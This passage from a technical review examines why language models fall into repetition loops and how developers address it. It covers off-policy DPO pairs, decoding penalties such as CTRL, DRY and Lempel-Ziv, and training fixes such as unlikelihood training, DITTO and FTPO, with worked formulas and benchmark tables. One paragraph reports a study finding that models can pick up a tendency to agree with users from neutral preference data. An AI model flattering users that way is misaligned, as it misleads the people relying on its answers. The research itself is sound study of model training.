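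The method is risky because DPO may not fully undo what the model learned from the rejected responses, some of which contain harmful material. Ren considers it safer when the rejected response is only slightly worse than the chosen one. He also suggests fine-tuning on a variety of acceptable answers instead, so that the model no longer assigns the rejected response a very low probability.

Methods that continually sample new responses from the model may share part of the problem. Ren's thesis describes a related form of likelihood displacement in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several new responses to each question and, like DPO, lowers the probability of some of them.

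### Penalising the reference model's own answer

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) keeps the fixed pairs and adds the reference model's greedy response to each prompt as a third response. The developer generates these greedy responses once, before training. Sun calls the method DPOP, but the same acronym refers to DPO-Positive (2024), a different method that penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability.

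Sun's penalty applies only while the model still gives the rejected response a higher log-probability than the chosen one. Its strength grows with that gap. Write s for the average log-probability per token of the greedy response. In the most successful version, the penalty before this weighting is

penalty = −(2/β_p) · log σ(−β_p · s − γ_p)

The settings β_p and γ_p were both 1 in the best run with Llama 3 8B. The penalty pushes s down, but more weakly as the response becomes less likely. When the typical token probability falls from 61% to 5%, the push becomes about five times weaker.

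The idea fits the simplified account of squeezing, in which lowering the probability of an already likely token spreads it across the others. The penalty raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 41.8% under plain DPO to 46.4% for Llama 3 8B, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Sun selected the settings by their scores on the same benchmark, which probably inflates these results. Another version using token-level unlikelihood, which directly lowers the probability of each token in the greedy response, reached 41.4% with Llama, slightly below plain DPO.

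Sun presents the method as a remedy for fixed, often off-policy data, but it also improved results in the Gemma run, which used a public dataset that *InCo-DPO* describes as containing on-policy samples (responses from the starting model). Sun did not measure repetition, and answers were longer on average than under plain DPO. The method also doesn't check whether the greedy response it penalises is good. If the model's preferred answer changes during training, the penalty still applies to the old one.

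### Why developers still use off-policy pairs

Off-policy pairs save work because developers can generate and label them once and reuse them for many models. Fresh sampling requires generating responses throughout training and a reliable judge to score each one, which restores many of the components that DPO was meant to remove. Off-policy data also lets a small model train on answers it could not write itself.

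The chosen responses need not be excellent. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* attributes the success of pairs from two weak models to the difference in quality within each pair. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, found no improvement from replacing the models that wrote the responses in an earlier dataset with better ones, probably because the rejected responses also improved, leaving too small a difference within each pair. Pairs with a larger difference worked much better. The best overall results came from combining pairs from a strong and a weak model with pairs that GPT had judged.

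The chosen and rejected responses must also differ in the quality the model is meant to learn. In a fifth of the unfiltered Olmo 3 pairs, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model could learn from such pairs to write longer answers, which have more room for repetition. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that pairs from only Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B underperformed. It therefore used several strong and several weak models, so that the trained model could not rely on the quirks of one model.

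*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models can pick up a tendency to agree with users from preference pairs on neutral subjects. A favourite phrase might spread in the same way, which would cause repetition across outputs even if no single answer looped. Training on pairs generated by the model itself would avoid importing another writer's habits, but could strengthen the model's own.

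### How much the comparisons can attribute to off-policy data

Most of these experiments test only the initial gap between the model and its data, because their "on-policy" pairs came from the starting model and then stayed fixed. In *InCo-DPO*, closing that gap raised win rates by one to three points. In Lanchantin and colleagues' test, refreshing the pairs during training raised the win rate by 30 points. The models, training settings and benchmark versions differed, so these gains are not directly comparable. Still, failing to refresh the pairs during training may do more damage than starting with another model's responses.

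None of the controlled comparisons counted repeated phrases or loops, so their findings on quality cannot be applied to repetition. Ren and Sutherland's degenerate examples are the closest evidence, and they suggest that rejected responses the model was unlikely to produce make repetition worse. Zhao and colleagues' results show that repetition can grow even when each round begins with the model's own new responses. Off-policy pairs therefore plausibly make repetition worse, but they are not necessary for it, and nobody has measured how much of it they cause.

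## How does CTRL's repetition penalty work, and does it solve the problem?

Developers can try to suppress repetition without retraining the model by changing the scores used to pick each token. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known way of doing this. The paper presented a 1.63-billion-parameter model that let users set its style by putting a code at the start of the text.

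Keskar and colleagues wanted to avoid both wrong answers and loops. Asked for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives most of the probability to Canberra but some to Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer. Greedy decoding picks Canberra every time but is prone to loops. They therefore kept decoding greedy, or nearly so, and divided the logit of every token already in the output by a constant, θ. They recommend a θ of about 1.2.

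Suppose that three tokens have logits of 5, 4 and 2, and that the output already contains the first. With θ set to 1.2, the penalty divides the first token's logit by 1.2, which lowers it to 4.17. The probability of sampling that token falls from 0.71 to 0.51, while the other two rise from 0.26 to 0.43 and from 0.04 to 0.06. Greedy decoding would still choose the first token, because its logit is still the highest, and would switch to the second only with θ above 1.25.

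Keskar and colleagues did not report how much repetition the penalty removed. They say only that this setting gives "a good balance" between truthful text and lack of repetition, and that the method depends on the model having learned reliable probabilities. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), which describes a similar Swedish model, reports tests of penalties from 1 to 2. Without a penalty, the model produced many repeated phrases. As the penalty increased, the length of its texts varied more, until the variation levelled off.

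### Why the same penalty can be weak, strong or backwards

The softmax function uses only the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the effect of CTRL's penalty depends on that number. The table shows the three logits shifted up and down by 10, with the first one divided by 1.2 each time.

| Logits | Probabilities without a penalty | Probabilities with the penalty |
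|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0.51, 0.43, 0.06 |
| 15, 14, 12 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0.16, 0.74, 0.10 |
| −5, −6, −8 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0.85, 0.14, 0.02 |

Dividing a repeated token's logit by 1.2 lowers it by a sixth if it is positive, so a logit of 5 drops by 0.83 and a logit of 15 by 2.5. If the logit is negative, dividing raises it, for example from −5 to −4.17, which makes the token more likely.

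Common software therefore divides positive logits by θ and multiplies negative ones by it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives this version, with typical values of θ between 1.1 and 1.3. In the last row of the table, −5 would become −6, and the probabilities would be 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The penalty now lowers negative logits too, but its strength still depends on how far a logit is from an arbitrary zero, and a logit of exactly zero does not change. A θ of 1.2 can be mild for one model and severe for another. Fine-tuning can also shift a model's logits, so a value that worked before DPO may not work afterwards.

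Converting the logits to log-probabilities first would remove this dependence, but the penalty would then be weakest for the repeats in which the model is most confident. A token with a probability of 0.999 has a log-probability of −0.001, and multiplying that by 1.2 barely changes it.

### Why a fixed penalty can fail on a confident model

Suppose training has sharpened a model's predictions, so that a repeated token has a logit of 12 and the only other candidate has a logit of 2. The repeated token's probability is 99.995%. CTRL's penalty, with θ at 1.2, lowers its logit to 10, but its probability is still 99.97%. With θ at 1.5 it would be 99.8%, and the two tokens would become equally likely only with θ at 6.

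DPO could cancel the penalty in the first example even without making the model nearly certain of its top token. In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, DPO raised the top token's typical probability from about 32% to 53%, assuming responses of 100 tokens. If the other logits stayed the same, the top token's logit would have to rise by about 0.87, slightly more than the 0.83 that a θ of 1.2 takes from a logit of 5.

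CTRL's penalty has two further weaknesses in long outputs. First, it does not increase with the number of times a token has appeared, although each repeat tends to make the next more likely. Second, nearly every plausible next token in a long answer has already appeared. Dividing all their positive logits by 1.2 has the same effect as raising the temperature to 1.2, which flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. Greedy decoding then picks the same token as it would without the penalty, unless a token that has not yet appeared overtakes it, and that token may well be irrelevant.

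### Penalties that subtract

Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the logit instead of dividing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* combines them in one formula:

new logit = old logit − α · (number of times the token has appeared) − β · (1 if it has appeared, otherwise 0)

The frequency penalty is α and the presence penalty is β. Both are subtracted from the logits, so their effect doesn't depend on where the logits lie relative to zero, which removes the flaw in CTRL's rule. But the presence penalty, like CTRL's, stays the same however often a token recurs. With β at 0.5, the repeated token in the sharpened example would still have more than 99.99% of the probability.

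A frequency penalty does grow with each occurrence, so with α at 0.5, the repeated token's logit would fall level with its rival's after 20 occurrences. But commas and words like "the" accumulate the penalty in the same way. If "the" has appeared 200 times in a long answer, even an α of 0.3 lowers its logit by 60, which in practice bans the word.

In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report that the reasoning model QwQ-32B, run with greedy decoding and a frequency penalty of 0.3, repeated one token until the growing penalty made it switch to another, which it then repeated.

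### Penalties on repeated spans

All the rules so far penalise individual tokens that have appeared before. Other methods check for repeated sequences of tokens, which is what a loop is.

N-gram blocking forbids any run of n tokens from occurring twice. When n is 4, the system checks whether the last three tokens have appeared together earlier and, if so, gives the token that followed them a probability of zero. This stops exact loops longer than a few tokens, but it also stops correct repetition. For example, if each word were one token, an article could name the New York Stock Exchange only once.

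DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a softer version. Weidmann and colleagues describe it as a penalty on any token that would extend a copy of earlier text. For each candidate token, the system finds the longest run at the end of the current text that also appeared earlier, directly before that same token. If this run has n tokens and n is at least L, the rule is

new logit = old logit − λ · b^(n − L)

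The main tests use λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and L = 2. In the text "the red door opened and the red door", with each word as one token, the last three words also appear earlier, followed by "opened". The penalty therefore lowers the logit of "opened" by 0.8 × 1.75, or 1.4. The word "and" has also appeared before, but it would not continue the copy, so its logit stays the same.

DRY's penalty grows quickly with the length of the copy, from 4.3 after five matching tokens to 7.5 after six and 13.1 after seven. In the sharpened example, the repeated token would still have a probability of 92% after six matching tokens but only 4% after seven. DRY can therefore break loops that a fixed penalty cannot, as long as at least one reasonable alternative is not also part of a copy.

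DRY also has a list of sequence breakers, such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks. It never penalises these tokens, and it stops matching when it reaches one, so speaker names and list markers can recur without building up a long match. However, the formula implies that DRY would not penalise the repeated word in a loop of one-word lines, because each match ends at the line break.

### A penalty based on compression

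The Lempel-Ziv (LZ) penalty is named after a family of file compression methods. When a passage has occurred before, these methods store a short pointer that records how far back it was and how long it is. A token that has not occurred recently needs its own full code, which takes about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens.

Ginart and colleagues calculate how many bits each candidate token would add if a compressor were storing the latest text. They multiply this number by 0.15 and add the result to the token's logit, so tokens that are hard to compress gain the most. The calculation has three cases:

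| Candidate token | Bits | Example | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the last 512 tokens | log₂(vocabulary size) | 128,000 tokens | +2.55 |
| Present, but does not extend a copy | log₂(distance back) | 64 tokens back | +0.90 |
| Extends a copy of length l from d tokens back | log₂(1 + (d − l − 1)/(l·d)) − 1 | l = 8, d = 20 | −0.14 |

The LZ penalty gives a fresh token an advantage of at most about 2.7 over one that continues a copy. Unlike DRY's penalty, this advantage hardly grows with the length of the copy. For copies from 100 tokens back, the penalty for extending a match of 31 tokens is only 0.14 larger than for extending a match of one. In the sharpened example, the repeated token would keep 99.9% of the probability. The LZ penalty may still end many real loops, because it needs to change only one token in the cycle, and the model may be less certain at that token.

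The limited window has an advantage over CTRL's penalty because it penalises only tokens that appear in the last 512, so using a common word once does not penalise it for the rest of a long answer.

### Tests on reasoning models

Ginart and colleagues tested their penalty on two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, using science questions from GPQA and problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with up to 24,000 tokens per answer. They tried six values of θ for CTRL's penalty, nine frequency penalties and a range of temperatures. They counted an output as a loop if a simple search found the same text in it at least 20 times and GPT-4o also classified it as a malfunction.

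CTRL's penalty reduced looping modestly, but even at its best setting, up to about 4% of answers still looped at low temperatures. The frequency penalty failed badly, even at low strengths. The LZ penalty almost eliminated loops, even under greedy decoding, without reducing accuracy.

Making CTRL's penalty stronger did not help. With θ at 1.5, R1-Distill-14B looped on up to 45.5% of GPQA questions and QwQ-32B on up to 86.9%. R1-Distill-14B also solved almost none of the AIME problems. The researchers attribute this to the strong penalty preventing the model from using tokens it needs, such as spaces and full stops. The text then breaks down, sometimes into more repetition. A developer who responds to loops by raising θ could therefore make them more common.

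The LZ result may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried three multipliers and chose 0.15 because 0.1 was sometimes too low and 0.2 sometimes too high. That range is narrow, and a different kind of model might need another value. They also expect the penalty to interfere when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" written 100 times.

### Tests of DRY, and the cost to other abilities

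Weidmann and colleagues compared DRY with the older penalties on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using prompts that ranged from open-ended dialogue to exact copying. They measured the share of generation steps that extended a copy of at least four tokens. They then repeated the comparison on Llama 3 70B, compressed to four bits per parameter, and tested it on MT-Bench (conversation, scored out of ten), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8k (school mathematics problems).

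| Method | Steps extending a copy, small models | Steps extending a copy, Llama 3 70B | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 8.8% | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| CTRL's penalty | 8.3% | 6.5% | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | 7.9% | – | – | – |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | – | – | – | – |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 3.5% | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 4.2% | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

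DRY roughly halved copying without a measurable loss on the other tests. CTRL's penalty reduced copying by less and lowered the GSM8k score by nearly four points, while n-gram blocking lowered it by eleven. A worked solution has to reuse the numbers and names in the problem, and both methods make that reuse less likely.

A control experiment supports the idea behind DRY. Penalising random tokens as often as DRY intervenes gave a copying rate of 12.1%, almost the same as with no penalty. DRY therefore reduces copying by targeting copied spans.

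The comparison has some weaknesses. The figures for CTRL's penalty on the small models average two settings, 1.1 and 1.2, so they may understate the better setting's effect. The figure for n-gram blocking is puzzling, because the paper lists a ban on repeated runs of four tokens, which should have reduced this kind of copying to zero. The small models also wrote at most 256 tokens at temperature 1, where severe loops are fairly rare, so the results provide little evidence about greedy decoding or very long answers.

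Readers noticed the damage to structured text. In a blind comparison using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, people preferred the formatting under DRY in 64% of cases and under CTRL's penalty in 8%. Some said CTRL's penalty had broken bulleted lists or led to the wrong speaker names.

DRY needs its sequence breakers to avoid similar damage. On prompts that asked for tables and scripted dialogue, DRY with breakers penalised a token required by the format at 1.2% of steps. Without the breakers, that figure rose to 28.4%, and there was slightly less copying.

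None of these comparisons includes a separate coding benchmark. Programs constantly reuse brackets, keywords and variable names, so the results on structured text and arithmetic suggest that the penalty could also harm code, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### A penalty that makes a speech model fall silent

Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, tested several penalties on full-duplex speech models, which listen and speak at the same time. These models produce a text token many times a second, even while listening, and use a special padding token when there are no words to output.

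The researchers played 40 recorded conversations to the model PersonaPlex for 20 minutes each. They counted a run as repetitive if at least 30% of the four-word sequences in two consecutive 32-word stretches were repeats, and as silent if the model said fewer than three words a minute for two minutes in a row. Every run also included a separate fix that stops the model from producing gibberish.

| Penalty | Runs with repetition | Runs with long silence | Words per minute |
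|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 4 | 159 |
| CTRL's penalty | 5 | 21 | 127 |
| LZ penalty | 31 | 10 | 141 |
| Bayesian penalty | 0 | 7 | 220 |
| Duplex repetition penalty | 0 | 5 | 77 |

CTRL's penalty removed most of the repetition but caused long silences in about half the runs, because it applied only to words and so made the padding token more likely. For example, if a word already used has a logit of 5, a new word 4 and the padding token 3, the padding token's probability is 9% without the penalty. With θ at 1.3, the setting that Kim and colleagues chose for their own method on this model, it rises to 17%, or to 23% if the model has used both words before.

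Their duplex repetition penalty first applies CTRL's rule, then raises the logits of all words by the same amount to restore the words' total probability. In the example, the padding token returns to 9%, and the probability taken from the used word goes to the new one. This correction alone cut silent runs from 21 to 13 and repetitive runs from 5 to 2. Adding a rule that gradually lowers the padding token's logit after 30 seconds of silence, if the user is quiet, left 5 silent runs and no repetitive ones.

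In ordinary text, the counterpart to the padding token is the token that ends an output. It does not appear until the output is over, so penalising used tokens makes it relatively more likely at every step. This might explain why the Swedish texts varied more in length as the penalty rose, and it could cause answers to stop too early.

The LZ penalty still allowed repetition in 31 runs, although it had prevented nearly all repetition in reasoning models. Kim and colleagues used its published settings without tuning them for speech, but chose the strength of their own penalty for each speech model. The published settings therefore do not transfer to every model, but tuned ones might have done better.

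*Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (Fan, Ma and Li, 2026) introduces the Bayesian penalty, which compares how often a token has appeared with how often it normally appears, so common words need not be penalised just for being common. In the speech test it eliminated repetition, but PersonaPlex spoke 220 words a minute, compared with its normal rate of about 83 before any repetition began. A model can therefore avoid both repetition and silence and still not speak normally.

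Penalties can also do harm before a model starts repeating itself. Kim and colleagues asked 15 people to compare speech from another model, Moshi, with and without the duplex penalty. Early in a conversation, listeners tended to find the speech without the penalty easier to understand and better suited to the context. Around the tenth minute, they found the speech with the penalty more natural. A penalty that switched on only when repetition began might avoid this early harm. DRY works roughly this way for exact copies.

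### Do these penalties still work after DPO?

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these penalties on the same model before and after DPO. Zhao and colleagues measured repetition at both stages but did not compare penalties.

The closest evidence comes from Weidmann and colleagues' tests, which included Llama 3.2 3B, a model Meta had trained with DPO. For that model, the share of steps extending a copy was 16.7% without a penalty, 9.3% with CTRL's penalty and 8.6% with DRY. Penalties can evidently reduce repetition in a model trained with DPO, but the figures cannot show whether DPO had made them less effective, because the researchers did not test the model as it was before DPO.

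Penalties also miss repetition across outputs, because they compare each token only with the text of the current conversation. DRY is further limited to detecting exact copies, so a model that keeps making the same point in different words would incur almost no penalty.

One penalty can't fix every kind of repetition, even within a single product. In the code-explaining system that Wang and colleagues studied, a presence penalty fixed only one of three kinds of loop.

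### What happens if penalised text becomes training data

A repetition penalty changes a model's output but not its weights, so the loops return if developers switch it off or share the model with someone who does not use it. The Bayesian penalty is a partial exception, because Fan and colleagues store its correction in the model's output layer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had collapsed into loops, this correction lowered the share of repeated word pairs from 7.3% to almost zero, which may be less than normal prose contains.

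Developers may use a penalty when they generate responses for synthetic preference data, but DPO then calculates the probability of those responses without the penalty. In the sharpened example, the model gives the alternative token a probability of about 0.005%. If DRY makes the model choose that token, the response will contain a token that the model would almost never write without the penalty. The response is therefore partly off-policy, even though the model being trained produced it.

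The effect on training would depend on whether the response is chosen or rejected. If it is chosen, DPO raises the probability of the unlikely token, and the model may learn to leave the loop on its own. If it is rejected, DPO lowers the probability of a token that was already very unlikely, and any squeezing not cancelled by raising the chosen response's probability would favour the repeated token.

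Using a repetition penalty when sampling training responses can also hide loops from the judge. Even if the responses are fresh, few will contain loops, so training has little chance to make loops less likely. The finished model might then seem fine with the penalty on but still loop without it.

DPO could also train the penalty's side effects into the model. If the chosen responses are generated with CTRL's penalty and the rejected ones without it, any lists the penalty breaks become one of the differences that DPO can amplify. Generating both with the same penalty would reduce this risk, but it would also remove most of the contrast between repetitive and non-repetitive text.

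## Can a model be trained not to repeat?

Training can reduce repetition, and so can DPO itself if the rejected responses in its preference pairs are ones that loop. The earliest methods lowered the probability of repeated tokens by adding a term to the ordinary training loss, without using preference pairs.

### Lowering the probability of repeated tokens

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that ordinary training is a main cause of repetition. It teaches a model to predict human text one token at a time but never corrects text the model writes by itself. In their tests, 62% of the model's top choices for the next word appeared in the preceding 128 words, compared with 49% of the actual next words in the human text.

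Unlikelihood training chooses a set C of unwanted tokens at each position and adds a loss that grows with their probability:

unlikelihood loss = −Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over the tokens c in C

In the token-level version, C contains every token that has already appeared, except the correct next one. The full loss adds this sum, multiplied by a weight α, to the usual −log p for the correct token. If the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", training raises the probability of "mat" and lowers that of "the", "cat", "sat" and "on".

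Rafailov and colleagues also use the name "unlikelihood" for a cruder method that they compared with DPO. It lowers the log-probability of the rejected response without any weighting. The two methods behave very differently, and the table shows how much a step of size one changes the unwanted token's logit under each.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Lowering its log-probability directly | Token-level unlikelihood |
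|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1% | −0.99 | −0.01 |

Token-level unlikelihood avoids most of the squeezing effect because it barely pushes down tokens that are already unlikely, whereas the direct method pushes those tokens down hardest. In the four-token example of squeezing, one direct step against the 1% token raised the leading token's probability from 70% to 80%. The same step on the unlikelihood loss raises it only to 70.1%.

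The token-level loss uses human text, which contains few loops, so it does little to train the model to avoid its own. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version. The model continues a passage, and the loss lowers the probability of every token in the continuation that belongs to a repeated n-gram. They mixed these updates equally with ordinary ones and needed fewer than 1,500 updates to reduce repetition substantially.

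### Training on artificial loops

Xu and colleagues, who measured the self-reinforcement effect, designed DITTO to reverse it. They take a sentence from the training data, repeat it until it fills the model's input, and train the model to find each repetition less likely than the one before. For a token in the nth repetition, the loss is

−log(1 − |pₙ − λ · pₙ₋₁|)

Here pₙ is the token's probability in this repetition and pₙ₋₁ is its probability in the previous one, which the update treats as fixed. The loss is zero when pₙ equals λ · pₙ₋₁. With λ at 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 last time should have 0.4 this time. If the model gives it 0.9 instead, the loss is 0.69. Half of the training uses these artificial loops and half uses ordinary text, so the model can still learn to reuse names and set phrases.

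Xu and colleagues compared the methods on their 750-million-parameter Wikipedia model. MAUVE, in the last column, measures how closely the generated text resembles human text overall, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy decoding | Repeated 4-grams, top-p sampling | MAUVE, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 1.40% | 0.34 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 0.47% | 0.57 |
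| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 7.6% | 0.08% | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 0.98% | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 1.1% | – |

Under greedy decoding, the combined unlikelihood method removed the most repetition, but it still repeated about seven times as much as people do, and its text usually had little to do with the passage it was continuing. Human judges preferred DITTO's text to that method's in 65% of comparisons. Under sampling, both unlikelihood methods repeated less than people do, while DITTO came close to the human rate.

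The methods also had different effects once a loop had begun. When the researchers fed repeated sentences to the models trained with unlikelihood, each repetition still made the next more likely. After DITTO, the probability of another repetition fell quickly with each one. Unlikelihood training apparently made loops less likely to start but didn't help the model end them.

### Labelling loops as rejected

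DPO can use the same idea without a special loss. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, tested this on GPT-2 Medium, which they had fine-tuned to predict the next sentence of web text. For each prompt, they generated one response with greedy decoding and another with beam search that blocked repeated 3-grams. They kept the pair only if the greedy response contained a repeated 3-gram, and labelled that response as rejected. This gave 49,285 synthetic pairs without a human or AI judge.

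Before this training, the model's greedy responses contained 15.2 repeated 3-grams on average, compared with 0.9 in human responses. DPO brought the number close to the human level, and the model's responses also shared more words with the human ones. The chosen responses came from a decoding method that blocks repeats, so DPO had in effect trained the model to avoid repeats without that method.

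The researchers' own method, Pairwise Cringe, performed about as well as DPO on repetition and slightly better on word overlap. It addresses a weakness of unlikelihood training, which lowers a token's probability without controlling which other tokens gain. For each token in the rejected response, Pairwise Cringe samples an alternative from the model's other top choices and trains the model to rank the alternative higher:

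loss per token = −log[e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + e^(s⁻))]

Here s* is the logit of the alternative and s⁻ is the logit of the rejected token. The method also raises the probability of the chosen response, and a gate reduces both parts of the update once the chosen response is much more likely than the rejected one. After one round of training, responses had 1.4 repeated 3-grams on average. Without the gate, the average was 1.2, but the responses shared fewer words with human responses than the model's responses did before training.

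GPT-2 is an old, small model, and the test covered only greedy decoding. In December 2025, Wang and colleagues used the same approach on the system that explains financial software. They made the rejected responses by repeating the faulty part 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, and used correct responses as the chosen ones. DPO greatly reduced all three kinds of loop and brought processing times back to normal, whereas a presence penalty had fixed only one kind.

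Training took 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each kind of loop, and the researchers expect to retrain when new kinds appear. Beam search also fixed all three kinds without training, provided it stopped as soon as it had five complete candidates. The repetition rate was zero with that setting and 60% without it. DPO may therefore not be the simplest remedy for a company with a few known loops.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) describes a 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model that runs on a phone. After each stage of training, the developers ran the model on a set of representative prompts and measured the share of outputs that got stuck in loops.

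| Stage just completed | Outputs with loops |
|---|---|
| Training on reasoning examples, before fine-tuning | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

For DPO, the fine-tuned model generated six responses to each prompt, five by sampling and one by greedy decoding. A judge model scored them, and the highest-scoring response became the chosen one. The rejected one was the lowest-scoring response, unless any of the six had looped, in which case it was a looping response regardless of score. Including a greedy response probably helped, because loops are most common with greedy decoding.

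Early in reinforcement learning, the developers subtracted points for repeated n-grams. They did not report a run without the rule for looping responses or without the n-gram penalty, so other changes at each stage may have contributed to the fall in looping. Still, supervised fine-tuning barely changed the loop rate, and DPO removed about 70% of the remaining loops.

### What the cure can cost

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, found that training against repetition can damage other abilities. They converted Qwen3.8-27B, which has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, into a model that writes one byte at a time, so a Chinese character takes three steps. After conversion, 46% of the model's answers contained repeated 8-grams.

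Ordinary penalties had no effect on this model because nearly every common byte appears within a few steps, so a presence or frequency penalty lowers all their scores together. The researchers therefore tried DPO. They sampled 61,600 responses with their loop-stopping software switched off, so that loops would show, and classed 11.9% as bad because they were repetitive or had reached the length limit. Each training pair had a clean response as the chosen one and a bad response to the same prompt as the rejected one.

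The rejected response was longer in 99% of pairs. The median lengths were 634 bytes for chosen responses and 4,918 for rejected ones. The researchers therefore divided each response's reward by its length:

r(y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] / length of y

loss = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − γ) − α · log π(y⁺|x) / length of y⁺

γ is the target for the minimum gap between the two rewards, and the last term is a fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. Dividing by length gives each byte of the chosen response almost eight times the weight of each byte of the rejected one in a pair with the median lengths.

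DPO on 4,460 pairs lowered the share of bad responses from 11.9% to 7.7%. But accuracy on 300 GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the answers became three times as long on average, although the preferred response was the shorter one in nearly every pair. Fine-tuning the model on the shortest of its own correct answers before running DPO gave an accuracy of 92.7%, recovering 12 of the 17 percentage points lost. This second run also used more pairs, so the extra fine-tuning may not explain the whole recovery.

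A further round reduced bad responses to 0.2%, but mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning. Of the 252 answers that contained any reasoning, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of it. The researchers attributed this to choosing the shortest clean response, which tended to have no reasoning. They later required the chosen response to have at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one, in the same language, and matched the total lengths of the two responses as closely as possible.

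With too few pairs, the model did not learn the preference it was trained on. A run on 218 pairs made repetition worse, and its preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model favours the chosen response, was only 37.5%. Supervised fine-tuning seemed to need less data. On a long Chinese task that had triggered repetition in 20% of samples, fine-tuning on 200 clean examples eliminated the repetition. Each of these results comes from one training run.

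Penalising repetition in a reinforcement learning reward carries a similar risk. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems more concisely. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a score based on how the response's length compared with that of the shortest correct response so far. In one experiment, they also subtracted the share of the response's tokens that belonged to repeated 3-grams. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 62.2% to 54.8%, with the largest fall on the hardest problems.

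Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and their scoring formula supports this. On its own, the length score subtracts at most 0.7 from a correct answer, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. With the repetition penalty added, a long correct answer with 40% of its tokens in repeated 3-grams can score 1 − 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.1, while a short wrong answer without repeats scores 0. Mathematical working constantly reuses expressions, so repeated 3-grams are a poor sign of a loop. The researchers suggest longer n-grams and a smaller weight, but tested neither.

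### Correcting the token where repetition starts

Much of this damage may come from changing whole responses to fix a fault that starts at one place. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how much that starting point matters. They generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model, found where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there using the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue. Under greedy decoding, the share of texts dominated by a repeated phrase fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. With top-p sampling, it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, though some of those loops might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway.

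They explain the result with an upper limit on the probability that a repeated phrase takes over a text:

probability of takeover ≤ R · ρ^ℓ

R is the risk of entering a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying in it for one more step, and ℓ is the number of steps it must last to dominate the text. Once the model is in the loop, the chance that it stays for ℓ steps is at most ρ^ℓ. If ℓ is 30, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts this limit from 0.74 to 0.21. A correction therefore only has to give the alternatives a little more probability at each step, or lower R by steering the model away before the loop begins, even if the loop remains possible.

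Final token preference optimisation (FTPO) trains on single tokens in this way. Paech, Roush and colleagues developed it in *Antislop* (2025) to remove stock phrases that a model repeats across separate outputs, which ordinary repetition penalties cannot detect. For example, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human text.

The researchers first list the phrases a model overuses. A program then checks the model's output as it is generated. Whenever a listed phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. This suppresses the phrases without any training but cuts generation speed by 69% to 96%. Each correction also provides a training example, in which the text before the phrase is the prompt, the phrase's first token is the rejected token, and several plausible alternatives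 are the chosen tokens. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen ones "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

The FTPO loss has three parts. For each chosen token c, let Δ be its logit minus that of the rejected token, and let g be the gap that training aims for. The first part averages the following quantity over the chosen tokens:

log(1 + e^(g − Δ))

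The weight of each token in this average is (g − Δ)/g, limited to values between 0 and 1, so a chosen token has no further effect once it leads by g. The second part penalises the chosen and rejected logits if they move more than a set distance from their values in the reference model. The third penalises any movement in the logits of all other tokens:

average of (new logit − reference logit)², over all other tokens

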